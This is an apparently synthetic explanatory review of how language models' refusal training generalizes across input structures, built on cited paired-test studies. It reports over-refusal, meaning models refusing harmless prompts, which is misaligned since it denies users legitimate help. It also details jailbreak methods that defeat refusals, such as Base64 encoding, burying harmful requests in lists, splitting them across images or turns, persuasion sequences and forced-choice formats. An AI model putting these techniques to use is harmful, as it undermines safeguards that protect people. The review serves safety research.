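# How refusal training in language models generalizes to unfamiliar input structures

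## Refusal training and what is meant by input structure

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A language model is a program that continues text one small piece (a token) at a time. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Pretraining doesn't make it refuse consistently, so developers train it to refuse afterwards, with far less data and mostly on short examples that consist of one request in one message and one reply. In use, the same request may appear as the seventh item in a list, after hundreds of worked examples, among documents that a search tool has fetched, or late in a long conversation. Whether the model still refuses in these arrangements is a question of generalization, the degree to which behaviour learned on some inputs appears on others.

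### How a model learns to refuse

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a good reply y, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make y more probable given x. Where x is harmful, y is a refusal. The quantity that training pushes down is the negative log-likelihood of the reply:

−log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

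Here yₜ is the t-th token of the reply, and x is the whole prompt, including its arrangement. The formula does not specify which feature of x made refusal the right response. If every harmful prompt in the data is also a short single question, then shortness predicts refusal along with harmfulness, and training may make the model's refusals depend on both.

Most developers then add preference training, reinforcement learning or both. Preference training takes two replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a judge (usually another language model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

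The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes a recent version of the whole process. To make supervised examples, researchers give a model their written safety policy together with a request, and sample several chains of reasoning with answers. A judge removes the answers that help with harm or refuse something innocent. Another model rewrites the remaining examples so that the reasoning reads as general deliberation rather than a recital of a policy. Training then uses the request without the policy, so the trained model has to supply the principles itself. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a response to a harmful request passes if it is a refusal or a "pivot" to something safe, while a response to a harmless request passes only if it answers.

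Those two requirements are in tension. During reinforcement learning, Reflection's safety teacher model improved its refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later step merged the safety teacher's behaviour with that of a more capable teacher, which reversed about half of the gain in refusal and most of the loss in compliance. The released model refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

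The standard for a good refusal has also changed. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's older practice as a binary choice between full compliance and outright refusal. For GPT-5 they used the reward r = h × s, where s scores how well the reply follows the safety policy and h scores how helpful it is, each from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little. A model trained this way may give general information but withhold the dangerous detail. For studying generalization, this still counts as a refusal because the model declines to give the harmful help requested.

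### What safety data look like

Safety data, the training examples that show or reward safe replies, including refusals, make up a small part of the whole. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, itemizes every dataset. In the supervised data for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 4% of prompts (89,642 of 2,268,468) come from three safety datasets. The preference data include 11,881 safety prompts out of 200,000, and each pair sets a large model's reply against a much smaller model's, so the replies differ more in quality than in willingness to help. The reinforcement learning data have no safety category. Counts of labelled prompts are only a rough guide to how much training affects safety, because the 32-billion-parameter version's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when the developers extended its reinforcement learning.

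The largest of the three safety datasets is WildJailbreak, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced. It holds about 262,000 prompt-reply pairs. These include 50,050 direct harmful requests with refusals, and 50,050 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones in their keywords or subject, with helpful answers. Another 82,728 prompts are harmful requests that a language model has rewritten to disguise them, using devices such as cover stories. The remaining 78,706 are harmless requests disguised in the same way.

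When the researchers in the same work fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the harmful prompts alone, it refused 54.4% of harmless prompts in disguise, against 1.6% for a model trained on all four types. It also gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of the disguised harmful prompts, against 1.7%, so a researcher who tested only harmful prompts would have preferred it. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers the general explanation that when a form accompanies only harmful requests in training, the model can learn to refuse because of the form itself. A list or a long conversation could presumably have the same effect. The remedy is to include harmless prompts in the same arrangement as the harmful ones.

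WildJailbreak's prompts vary in wording, but every example consists of a single prompt and a single reply. Research experiments often use much smaller datasets with the same structure. *TRACE* (2026), a method for making models safer in conversation, trains on 400 single-turn examples, whose preferred replies contain 222 distinct refusals with a median length of 14 words. Public safety data made for training is scarce. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 112 were only for evaluation, while six consisted of good exchanges written for training.

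Commercial data are broader than this. Reflection's supervised examples include conversations in which earlier replies already contain harmful material and the model learns to recover in the last one. Its reinforcement learning tasks, with five harmful tasks for each harmless one, include conversations, disguised requests and tool use, although most are still single-turn. However, a list of task types is not enough to establish coverage, which means both which input structures the safety data contain and how much of each structure's range they include. For example, training on three-turn conversations may not help a model at all at the thirtieth turn.

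### Structure and content

A prompt's content is what it asks for, its wording is how the request is phrased, and its input structure is how the prompt is arranged. Much research on refusals varies only the wording. Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in which two prompts ask for the same technical figures about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. The model fully answers the neutrally phrased prompt and refuses the one that sounds more suspicious. Both prompts have the same structure, a single request in a single message. Translating or encoding a request also changes its surface without changing what surrounds it.

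The arrangements relevant to refusal vary along five axes. In the table, R is one harmful request with fixed wording, h is a harmless request, (q, a) is a question with its answer, D is a document, and (u, m) is an earlier user message with the model's reply. Each arrangement is compared with an input containing only R.

| Axis | What varies | Schematic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | How many requests one message holds | h₁, h₂, R, h₃ |
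| Order | Where R stands among the same items | R, h₁, h₂, h₃ |
| Demonstrations | How many worked examples come before R | (q₁, a₁), …, (qₖ, aₖ), R |
| Documents | How much other text shares the prompt with R | D₁, …, Dₙ, R |
| Turns | How much conversation comes before R | (u₁, m₁), …, (uₜ, mₜ), R |

Structural transfer occurs when a model learns safe behaviour on one of these arrangements and also shows it on another with the same content. Informally, if a structurally safe model refuses R on its own, it also refuses R in every row.

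The axes are easier to define separately than to vary separately in an experiment. Adding documents or demonstrations also makes a prompt longer, and adding items changes the position of R as well as the count. Demonstrations, or "shots", also allow in-context learning, which means that a language model can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. Fifty arithmetic questions with answers and fifty dangerous questions with compliant answers have the same structure, but only the dangerous set demonstrates compliance with harmful requests. An experiment that uses the dangerous set therefore changes the prompt's content as well as its structure. The same is true of an experiment that uses a conversation in which the model has already complied with a harmful request.

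### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed mismatched generalization as an explanation for failed refusals, and most later work starts from it. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training, so a model can learn to follow instructions in a form that never occurs in the safety data. When a harmful request arrives in that form, the model can still follow it but does not refuse. The clearest example was Base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 3% of 32 harmful prompts in plain English, and to 34% when both the prompt and the requested reply were in Base64.

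Their other examples include a structural one, "many random requests written in a row". When 32 harmful prompts were placed among such distractors, GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 14 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 15. Without the distractors, GPT-4 gave one harmful reply and Claude v1.3 gave none. Those models are long out of date and the sample is tiny, but this is the right kind of comparison because the harmful requests stay the same while their surroundings change.

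Wei and colleagues could not inspect either company's training data, so their support for the explanation is indirect. The WildJailbreak experiments provide more direct evidence because the researchers chose the training data. A model trained with no refusal examples gave harmful replies to 59.1% of direct harmful requests and 71.0% of disguised ones. For a model trained on the direct half of WildJailbreak, which includes both harmful and harmless requests, the rates were 1.9% and 57.5%. Learning to refuse direct requests therefore generalized only weakly to disguised ones. Because the disguises change a request's wording, this result makes a structural gap plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

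The other failure that Wei and colleagues describe is competing objectives. Developers train a model to produce likely text, follow instructions and be safe, and some prompts put these aims in conflict. This can happen even when the safety data cover such prompts well. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the optimization objective, which determines how training weighs the aims, and not to the dataset or the size of the model. They think scale does not fix mismatched generalization either, and may worsen it, because a larger model understands more forms of input. Broader safety data at least address the cause of mismatched generalization.

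For structure, the two explanations tend to be hard to separate. Suppose a model refuses R alone but complies after a hundred demonstrations. Such prompts are probably rare in its safety data, which suggests a mismatch. But in-context learning also pushes the model to continue the pattern, which suggests a conflict of aims. The failure rate is not enough to distinguish the two, but a training experiment can help somewhat. If adding refusals in that arrangement to the training data restores refusal, missing coverage was probably a large part of the problem.

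### How researchers measure refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful reply. A judge J, human or automatic, scores each reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and the rate over n prompts is (1/n) Σ J. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates are unsound. Two rates support a conclusion only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures them validly. For instance, a rate based on one attempt per prompt is not comparable to one based on the best of fifty attempts, although both are called attack success rates.

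A test that puts the same requests into different structures can also keep the judge and the number of attempts fixed, which removes much of this difficulty. The judge's errors may still depend on structure. Reflection showed its judge the original harmful request behind each disguised prompt, and found that this made the judge more accurate in cases including those where the harmful request appeared alongside harmless questions.

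A low refusal rate or a low attack success rate can mislead on its own, because the model may have failed to understand the input. Wei and colleagues allowed for this by labeling each response as refused, complied, or unclear. On the Base64 prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, refused only 6% of the time and gave harmful replies only 3% of the time. The other 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. Its attack success rate made it look far safer than GPT-4 for reasons unrelated to safety training. The same problem can arise when a model loses track of the request in a long prompt. A good test therefore also checks whether the model can answer a harmless request in the same position.

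Researchers also use harmless requests to measure over-refusal, which is when a model refuses requests that do no harm. When Wu and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on refusals, its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky, rose from 25.7% to 78.9%. Showing that a model has learned to refuse harmful requests in lists, rather than all lists, requires harmless test prompts that are also lists.

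Negative log-likelihood, the training quantity described above, is also a finer measure. Researchers write a harmful reply in advance and compute the negative log-likelihood the model assigns to it; a lower value means a more likely reply. If the reply's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the value falls from 13.8 to 6.9 (in natural logarithms), while a hundred sampled replies would probably show no change. This sensitivity is useful in experiments that add demonstrations step by step, where the value falls roughly as a power law. However, the measure requires access to the model's probabilities. It also covers only one wording of the reply, so it cannot replace counting how often the model actually writes harmful replies.

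Developers already test structure separately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety document published with the model) reports single-turn and multi-turn tests under separate headings. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, concludes that behaviour learned from single-turn examples does "not reliably transfer" to conversations. That finding may not hold for lists, documents or demonstrations, or for models trained differently. For each axis, the evidence has to show whether a refusal learned on short, single requests still appears when the same request is arranged differently. Where it does not, the evidence also has to show how much of that arrangement's range the safety data must cover before the refusal appears.

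## Paired tests that rearrange the same request

A paired test gives a model the same harmful request in two arrangements and compares the replies. Because the request is the same, its danger or obscurity can't explain a difference between the replies. Wei and colleagues' comparison with and without distractors was a small test of this kind. Later studies use hundreds or thousands of requests and vary turns, images, lists and answer formats.

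Each reply in a pair is either harmful or safe, so a pair has four possible outcomes. Suppose b of n requests draw a harmful reply only in the new arrangement, and c draw one only in the original. The difference between the two attack success rates is then (b − c)/n. If b and c are both ten, the rates are identical, even though the arrangement changed the outcome for twenty requests. Average rates can therefore hide a structural effect, so it helps to report b and c as well.

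### A definition of structural safety

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) formally defined the idea in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. Their definition uses two sets of inputs and a one-to-one link M between them. For example, M might pair each single-message request with the same text split over several messages. The link is structural if the two inputs in every pair have the same meaning and are equally harmful. Researchers can show that two inputs have the same meaning by comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or by specifying a transformation that reasonably preserves meaning, such as translation. A system is *M-link safe* if, whenever it replies safely to an input in one set, it also replies safely to that input's partner in the other. A safeguard solves structural safety for a class of links, such as all translations, if it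 makes the system M-link safe for every link M in the class.

In the notation above, M-link safety requires b = c = 0. This standard is strict because most models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt once may comply with the identical prompt the next time. In practice, researchers estimate how often the requirement fails. The definition also sets no minimum level of safety, so a model that complies with every harmful request is M-link safe, as is a model that refuses everything. The property is only informative alongside an ordinary attack success rate and a measure of over-refusal.

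### Turns and images

For their text experiments, Broomfield and colleagues used a language model to expand AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, into 4,136 instructions. They wrote each instruction in six variants, which ask for a reply in one of three forms (enciphered English, Welsh or Tamil) and are sent either in a single message or over several turns. They gave the resulting 24,816 prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They used StrongREJECT to score each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it engages with the harmful aim, and counted any reply scoring above 0 as harmful.

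On average, 21.0% of single-turn prompts and 24.1% of multi-turn prompts drew a harmful reply. Although these averages are close, the two arrangements of a request often had different results. Of the requests that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus in at least one arrangement, about half succeeded in only one (41.7% only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single message).

Every one of these pairs asks for output in a cipher or in a language with little text on the web, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiple turns in ordinary English conversation. That effect depends on the form of the output. A preview version of GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 42% of the single-turn cipher prompts and 48% of the multi-turn ones, but in Welsh the rate fell from 58% for single-turn prompts to 4% for multi-turn ones. StrongREJECT gives a score of 0 both to refusals and to replies from a model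 that failed to decode the prompt, so the drop in Welsh may reflect a loss of comprehension rather than a gain in safety.

The same study's image experiments show larger differences. They use 13 variants of each of 500 harmful instructions, including plain text, a single image containing the words, and several images containing a piece each. The average attack success rate was 16.4% across the single-image variants and 28.4% across the multiple-image variants. The table gives the rates for English text and for the simplest images, without added colour or encoding.

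| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

How safely a model handles a text request predicts very little about how safely it handles the same request rearranged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as safe with one image as with text but less safe with several, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was least safe with one image. No ranking of structures from safe to unsafe fits all six models.

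When the images contained Welsh or Tamil, the models understood only 2.83% of the instructions, compared with 44.82% when the same languages came as text. A low attack success rate on those images is therefore little evidence of safety. The study also put 90 harmless instructions into two of the unusual image formats, and Claude Sonnet refused 69.44% of them. At least some of its safety on such inputs probably came from refusing the format itself. All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are out of date.

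Other studies suggest that models give more harmful replies in longer conversations, but these studies control the content less tightly. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that take images as well as text on single prompts and on dialogues of two to eight turns. Harmful replies generally increased with the number of turns, and going from a single prompt to two turns affected the Gemma 3 models more than any other family. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the first turn to roughly 45% by the eleventh. But an adversarial user kept pressing after each refusal, so the later prompts contained persuasion that the first one lacked. The study cautions that accumulated context may not be the only cause of the decline.

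### Rewriting the input into plain English

If a model refuses a request in plain English but complies with the same request in pieces, a system could put the pieces back together before deciding whether to answer. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that does this. A model first rewrites the whole input as a plain English instruction, without answering it. The base model then replies to the rewritten version. If it refuses, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the base model answers the original input.

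They tested the guardrail on GPT-4o with the two image formats that had been most effective against that model, and also used GPT-4o for the rewriting. The attack success rate fell from 44% to 6%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used moderation system from Nvidia, lowered it to 7% but raised the refusal rate on harmless inputs from 13% to 42%, compared with 17% for the rewriting guardrail.

No weights changed in this experiment, so GPT-4o must already have been able to refuse most of these requests. This is fairly good evidence that its refusals failed to transfer between structures, rather than that it hadn't learned to regard the requests as harmful. It isn't conclusive, because the rewriter is asked for the core intent of the input and may state a harmful aim more openly than the original did. That alone can make a model more likely to refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long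 Contexts?* (2026) compared harmful requests stated outright in a long prompt with the same aims scattered in fragments. The open model gpt-oss-120b stayed safe on 91% of the stated requests and on 68–71% of those it had to piece together. The guardrail also depends on a rewriter that understands the input. The experiment covered only one model and two image formats, and condensing a long conversation into one instruction would probably lose details that matter.

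### Several requests in one message

Few studies test the number of items directly. The most thorough, *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), placed one harmful question among harmless ones in a single prompt. Developers use prompts like this to save money, since the instructions at the top are processed only once for several questions. The harmful questions came from two public test sets, JailbreakBench (100 questions) and StrongREJECT (313 questions, from the same project as the judge described above).

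When these questions were asked alone, GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all had attack success rates of 0% on JailbreakBench. Adding harmless questions to the same prompt raised the rates to 52%, 66% and 53%. On StrongREJECT, the rates rose from under 1% to 41%, 74% and 59%. These commercial models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer versions have since replaced them. They had far more extensive safety training than the models in the earlier tests, but they still failed on very ordinary-looking prompts.

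The attack success rate rose steeply over the first few added questions and then levelled off. Prompt length is unlikely to explain this. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, lists averaging 906 tokens produced a 55% success rate, while a method that surrounds the request with long text produced 40% with 6,654 tokens. The lists also contain no answers, so the model has no examples of compliance to imitate. The subject of the harmless questions matters as well as their number. On Microsoft's Phi-4, changing only the subject moved the rate between 12% and 65%.

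The position of the harmful question also matters. When Kim and colleagues moved it from first to last in lists of seven, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 37% to 3% on Phi-4, and from 51% to 33% on GPT-5.3-Chat. The 33% is still high for questions that GPT-5.3-Chat always handled safely when they were asked alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model recognizes harmful intent more easily when the question comes late. But a model usually answers a list in order, so moving the question also changes how much of the reply comes before the harmful part. The test doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the question's position in the prompt.

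One explanation involves reward models, which score replies during training. Kim and colleagues used four public reward models to score three possible replies to a list of questions: refusing everything, refusing only the harmful question, and answering everything. As they added harmless questions, the scores of both kinds of refusal fell relative to full compliance. In long enough lists, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything, which makes sense because a blanket refusal withholds more harmless help as the list grows. A model trained on such scores would have competing objectives even if its safety data contained lists. Companies keep their own reward models private, so this explanation remains a conjecture for commercial models.

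Lists also make scoring harder, because a single reply can refuse one item and answer the rest, or refuse an item and then partly answer it. For such mixed replies, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats a refusal as an intermediate signal and separately scores how far the reply legitimizes the harmful aim and how far it enables that aim. Kim and colleagues instead took a majority vote of three automatic classifiers. When they tried one of these, Llama Guard 4, as a filter on incoming prompts, it flagged 92% of harmful questions on their own but only 27% in lists of nine. If it also misses harmful passages within long replies, some of the published rates are too low.

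### Earlier requests in the same conversation

Paired tests can also vary what comes before a request in the conversation. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a technique from social psychology in which a person asks for something excessive, gets refused, and then asks for less. Nine commercial models each received 60 small requests, ten times in each of three conditions. The small request was either the entire conversation, a follow-up to a larger version that the model had usually refused, or a follow-up to a harmless factual question on the same topic. Two judge models from other companies saw only the final request and reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both agreed. The table shows how often each model complied.

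| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
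| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The larger request raised compliance in four Anthropic models and lowered it in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5 complied about equally often when asked directly, so different baseline rates don't explain why their compliance moved in opposite directions.

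The middle column may be more important for structural transfer. A single harmless exchange made all nine models less compliant, by 17.8 percentage points in a pooled estimate. Compliance would have risen if extra turns simply moved a model away from its safety data and weakened its refusals. A researcher who compared the larger request only with the harmless question, and not with a direct request, would also have drawn the wrong conclusion for five of the nine models.

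Jordan included another control, in which the earlier refusal was about an unrelated topic. Every model complied more after the related refusal than after the unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. So both the topic of the earlier turn and its ending in a refusal mattered.

These results provide little evidence about plainly harmful requests. The 60 items ask for a negative opinion about some class of real institutions, and Jordan kept only items that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. Small changes can easily switch a model between refusing and answering requests this close to the boundary. In a second experiment, six models received requests from public benchmarks that they had refused on some attempts and answered on others. The larger request did not significantly increase compliance on any model, and on Opus 5 compliance fell by 13.3 points. Neither experiment included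 the most harmful benchmark prompts.

Jordan also took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and had models rewrite them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of the rewritten requests on every attempt. Paired tests therefore need to control content closely, because a rearrangement that also slightly softens the request could change refusals a lot for reasons unrelated to structure.

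### Questions with fixed answers

Forms, quizzes and moderation tools often require a model to pick from a list of answers, which leaves it no obvious way to decline. An early comparison, *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), tested thirteen models on 1,442 harmful queries in three forms. The models answered each query as an open question, chose the better of a harmful answer and a refusal, and judged whether a given answer was safe. They failed on at most 2.7% of the open questions, but on 4.3% to 66.1% of the choices and 7.7% to 50.1% of the judgments. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0%, 6.5% and 15.1%, respectively.

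The figures for choosing and judging measure whether a model can recognize a harmful answer, not whether it declines to write one. A refusal to choose counts as an error, and such refusals account for 13.9 points of Llama 2 13B's 31.6% failure rate on the choices. Asking models to reason first also made most of them worse at choosing, with Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate rising from 4.3% to 13.9%. *SG-Bench* tested models that are now old, and it is mainly of historical interest as an early demonstration that a model can be safe on one task and perform poorly on a related one.

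Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing refusal in *When Choices Become Risks*. They wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese, translated them into English, and gave each one four harmful answers. The seven prompt formats range from the open question alone to prompts that require the model to choose an option, explain its choice, and give a procedure. Besides an ordinary attack success rate, they measured how often a reply contained concrete steps or information that would substantially help someone cause harm. This stricter measure suits the comparison better because the ordinary rate also counts multiple-choice replies that only argue for a harmful option, and an open question has no options to argue for.

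By the stricter measure, the average rate over 14 models rose from 5.0% on the open English questions to 51.7% when the model had to choose and explain. In Chinese it rose from 4.7% to 53.4%. Adding an explicit demand for a procedure and a better method lowered these rates to 44.1% and 31.6%, perhaps because it made the harmful purpose more obvious. The models varied widely. On the English questions, the highest ordinary attack success rate in any format was 4.3% for GPT-5, 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 34.3% for GPT-4o and 96.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

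This effect is only partly structural, because the four options put harmful material into the prompt that the open question doesn't contain. The study's controls suggest that the multiple-choice format doesn't cause the failure without this material. When Chen and colleagues removed the options but still told GPT-4o to answer and explain, the attack success rate on the Chinese questions fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. Removing the demand to explain made almost no difference. In another control, they kept the harmful question but made the options harmless. Four models that had given seriously harmful replies 27% to 71% of the time then did so at most 2% of the time, although they still chose an option.

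The lack of an option to refuse also contributes. When Chen and colleagues added a fifth option that let the model decline, the English rate fell from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max. Evidently these models could recognize most of the questions as ones to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, going from 70.0% to 64.7%, though fine-tuning on refusals in this format helped. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models also wrongly refused more often to rate offensive language when the prompt didn't force a response. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time in that condition. Forcing an answer can therefore suppress both correct and mistaken refusals without changing how well a model detects harm.

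A good result on one set of questions may not hold on another. In Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4's rate never exceeded 5.7% on questions written by people but reached 99.7% on questions written by GPT-5. GPT-5's own rate on those questions reached 82.7%. The GPT-5 questions may be subtler or more ambiguous than the human ones, so the difference may reflect content as well as format.

### How large a difference must be

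A model may refuse a prompt one time but not the next, even when the prompt is identical. Part of this variation arises because servers save time by processing several users' prompts together, though without combining them into a single prompt. The number of prompts processed together can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting tiny rounding differences may lead the model to choose a different word.

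*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often refusals change when the server groups requests differently. In three small models with random sampling turned off, changing the grouping altered 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals that the automatic scorer misclassified. The corrected rate for the whole set is about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate from automatic scoring ranged from zero to 2.39%. In a rerun of 55 suspect prompts, 22 labels changed on standard software and none changed on software that keeps the arithmetic the same for every group size.

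These figures give a rough noise floor for paired tests. Differences of 40 or 50 points, such as those for lists, are far above it. Broomfield and colleagues found a 3.1-point difference between single-turn and multi-turn prompts, which is above the usual noise, but only slightly if the model is one of the unstable ones. Kadadekar's main experiment used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and large commercial systems may behave differently. Random sampling adds more variation, so repeated trials like Jordan's are valuable.

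Judges can introduce much larger errors. When Mou and colleagues scored the same ChatGPT replies with four judges, the failure rate ranged from 14.9% to 38.7%. A paired test therefore needs to use the same judge for both arrangements.

### Released models and unknown training data

Developers sometimes report single-turn and multi-turn safety results for a released model, as Anthropic does for Claude Sonnet 5. These results are a paired test only if both sets contain the same requests and the same judge scores them. If the multi-turn set has different requests, or a simulated user who argues back, the difference between the results reflects content as well as structure. *SayDo* (2026) tests recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on single-turn prompts and as controllers of a robot. The same caution applies to this comparison, because controlling a robot is a different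 task from answering a question and can fail in different ways.

A paired test that finds no failures also proves less than it might seem to. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how far such a result should change one's beliefs. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful replies is either a worrying p₁ or an acceptable p₀. After n independent prompts with no harmful reply, the odds in favour of the worrying rate are multiplied by

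Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

With p₁ = 1%, p₀ = 0.5% and the 100 questions of JailbreakBench, Λ₀ is about 0.60, so a perfect score leaves the odds of the higher failure rate at more than half their original value. Reducing those odds tenfold would take 458 prompts without a failure. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is still 0.77 after 520 prompts. The calculation applies to each arrangement separately. A perfect score on lists of seven is no evidence about lists of seventy unless safety generalizes between them, which Kaur treats as a separate condition that more prompts of the same kind can't satisfy.

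One reproducible failure is enough to show that a system isn't M-link safe, but its cause is harder to establish because outsiders seldom know what the safety data contained. If a commercial model refuses a question alone but answers it in a list, they can't tell whether the safety data lacked such lists or the model had competing objectives. If another model refuses in both arrangements, it may have generalized from single requests, which would be structural transfer, or it may have seen thousands of harmful lists in training. Paired tests are more informative on models with published training data, such as Olmo 3, because researchers can check that an arrangement was absent from the data before testing whether refusals carried over to it.

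## Experiments that add documents and length

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program called a retriever finds documents related to the user's question and the system puts them in the prompt ahead of the question. Company chatbots use RAG to answer from internal files, and search assistants use it to answer from the web. In these systems, a harmful request R reaches the model as i, D₁, …, Dₙ, R, where i is an instruction, often to answer only from the documents, and D₁, …, Dₙ are the retrieved documents.

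Adding documents to a prompt lengthens it by hundreds or thousands of words. Most of those words concern the subject of the harmful request, and some may contain the answer. The model also has to extract and summarize information from sources, a task that short refusal examples don't include. Because these changes happen together, a drop in refusals after retrieval could come from any of them.

### Safe documents and unsafe replies

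In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions with and without retrieval. For each question, the retriever picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and an automatic judge classified the replies. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of the questions without documents and to 9.2% with them. Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe replies with retrieval.

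Two judge models checked the documents, and 94.7% of the five-paragraph sets contained no harmful answer to the question. The table shows the share of unsafe replies for seven of the models.

| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
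| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

The first column covers all the questions and the second only those that retrieved safe documents, but this hardly affects the comparison. Even if all of Llama 3 8B's unsafe replies without documents had been to questions in the second column, its unsafe rate on those questions would have been below 0.4%. The last column is harder to interpret because most of the unsafe documents were about malware, and models may answer malware questions more readily whatever the documents contain.

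An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe replies that followed safe documents. In some, the model had put harmless information to harmful use. In others, it had added its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training doesn't cover the instruction to synthesize sources, and that once a model starts on that task, it also draws on knowledge it would otherwise withhold, which would be another case of mismatched generalization. But the experiment doesn't test this directly, because no condition gave the models the new instruction without the documents.

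Gemma 7B's low rate of unsafe replies makes it seem like an exception, but is poor evidence that its refusals carried over to prompts with documents, because the model was bad at the task. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, it refused 22.2% of the time and answered 42.5% correctly. The other ten models each refused at most 4.7% of the time and answered at least 63.6% correctly.

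A single document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents tended to make them less safe. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, also found that one document had a large effect, but that adding more had little further effect. They tested agents, which are programs that let a model decide whether to search. On SafeArena, a set of harmful web tasks, Gemma 3 4B refused 88% of requests on its own, 63% as an agent with access to Wikipedia, and 57% to 61% as an agent with access to the web. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, most of the decline in refusals occurred with one search and one document. Four rounds of searching with ten documents each lowered refusals only slightly further, and better search queries didn't make the model less safe.

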